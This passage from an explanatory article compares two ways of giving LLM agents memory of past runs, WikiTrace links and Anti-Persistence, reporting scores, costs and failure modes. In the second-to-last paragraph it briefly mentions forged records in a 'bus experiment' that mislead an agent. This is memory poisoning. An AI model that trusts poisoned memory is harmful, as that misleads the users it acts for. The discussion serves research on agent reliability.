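It is less certain that opening the source runs caused the improvement. Unlike the version with lessons alone, the version with links also labels each lesson as coming from a success or a failure, and warns that explanations of failed runs are often wrong. WikiTrace also scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher in runs where the agent never opened a source, and the labels and warning may have helped there. But the agent chose when to open a source, and did so less often on easy tasks, so these runs may differ from the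 rest in other ways too.

About half of the average gain from the links came from the two sets of crafting tasks, where scores varied a lot between repetitions. With another model, GLM-5.3-flash, the gain over lessons alone was 1.8 points.

In the three simulated worlds where the researchers counted how often agents opened a source, agents did so in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Judge models found that the source changed the agent's plan 43% of the time, but they often disagreed about this label. The advantage over lessons alone was 10.4 points when a problem or a doubt had prompted the agent to look, and 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong.

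### What each remedy can miss

Storing lessons often hurt in one of the studies behind these two remedies and clearly helped in the other. But WikiTrace builds its memory once, from runs the agent made without memory, so no earlier lesson could have influenced them. If the agent kept learning, a link might lead to a run that a wrong lesson had shaped, such as the one where moving the vase closer to the lamp seemed to work. Nobody has tested the two designs against each other or run WikiTrace for ten rounds.

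Anti-Persistence assumes that a model can draw good advice from the runs whenever it needs it. A one-off misreading disappears with the advice, but a model that tends to misread a certain kind of run may repeat the mistake on every task. The model that wrote the rule about the vase did so even though its input included the run that contradicted the rule.

WikiTrace depends on the agent knowing when to check. The conditions in its prompt don't clearly cover a specific, confidently worded rule drawn from successful runs, such as the rule about the vase. An agent that follows that rule declares the task finished and can no longer check. It would have to check the rule beforehand as a routine precaution, which was the reason for 38% of the checks.

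The extra running costs were modest in both studies. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored runs, although this count doesn't include the length of each call. The method also gives up the benefit of reusing lessons that have proved reliable. WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as the lessons alone. It puts every lesson in the context, about 140 after 50 practice runs in ALFWorld, so a much larger memory would need a way to select among them.

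Neither remedy helps much when the stored run is accurate but misleading. If a good tool failed by chance, its run contains a real failure, so a lesson against the tool will seem supported. If someone has moved the lamp since the run, the record will still place it on desk 1. If the records are forged, as in the bus experiment, checking the source would make the agent more confident in the wrong choice.

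These cases call for new evidence. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that tests a lesson before storing it. An agent tries the lesson on the original task, on similar tasks, and on cases where it might not apply or might disrupt something that already works. If the lesson helps with similar tasks but does harm elsewhere, a model rewrites it with a narrower condition. A few trials would probably expose the flaw in the rule about the vase. A lesson based on one unlucky failure could take many more trials to check, and the agent needs somewhere safe to run them, such as a household simulation it can repeat freely, because it can't cancel a real customer's order just to test a lesson.
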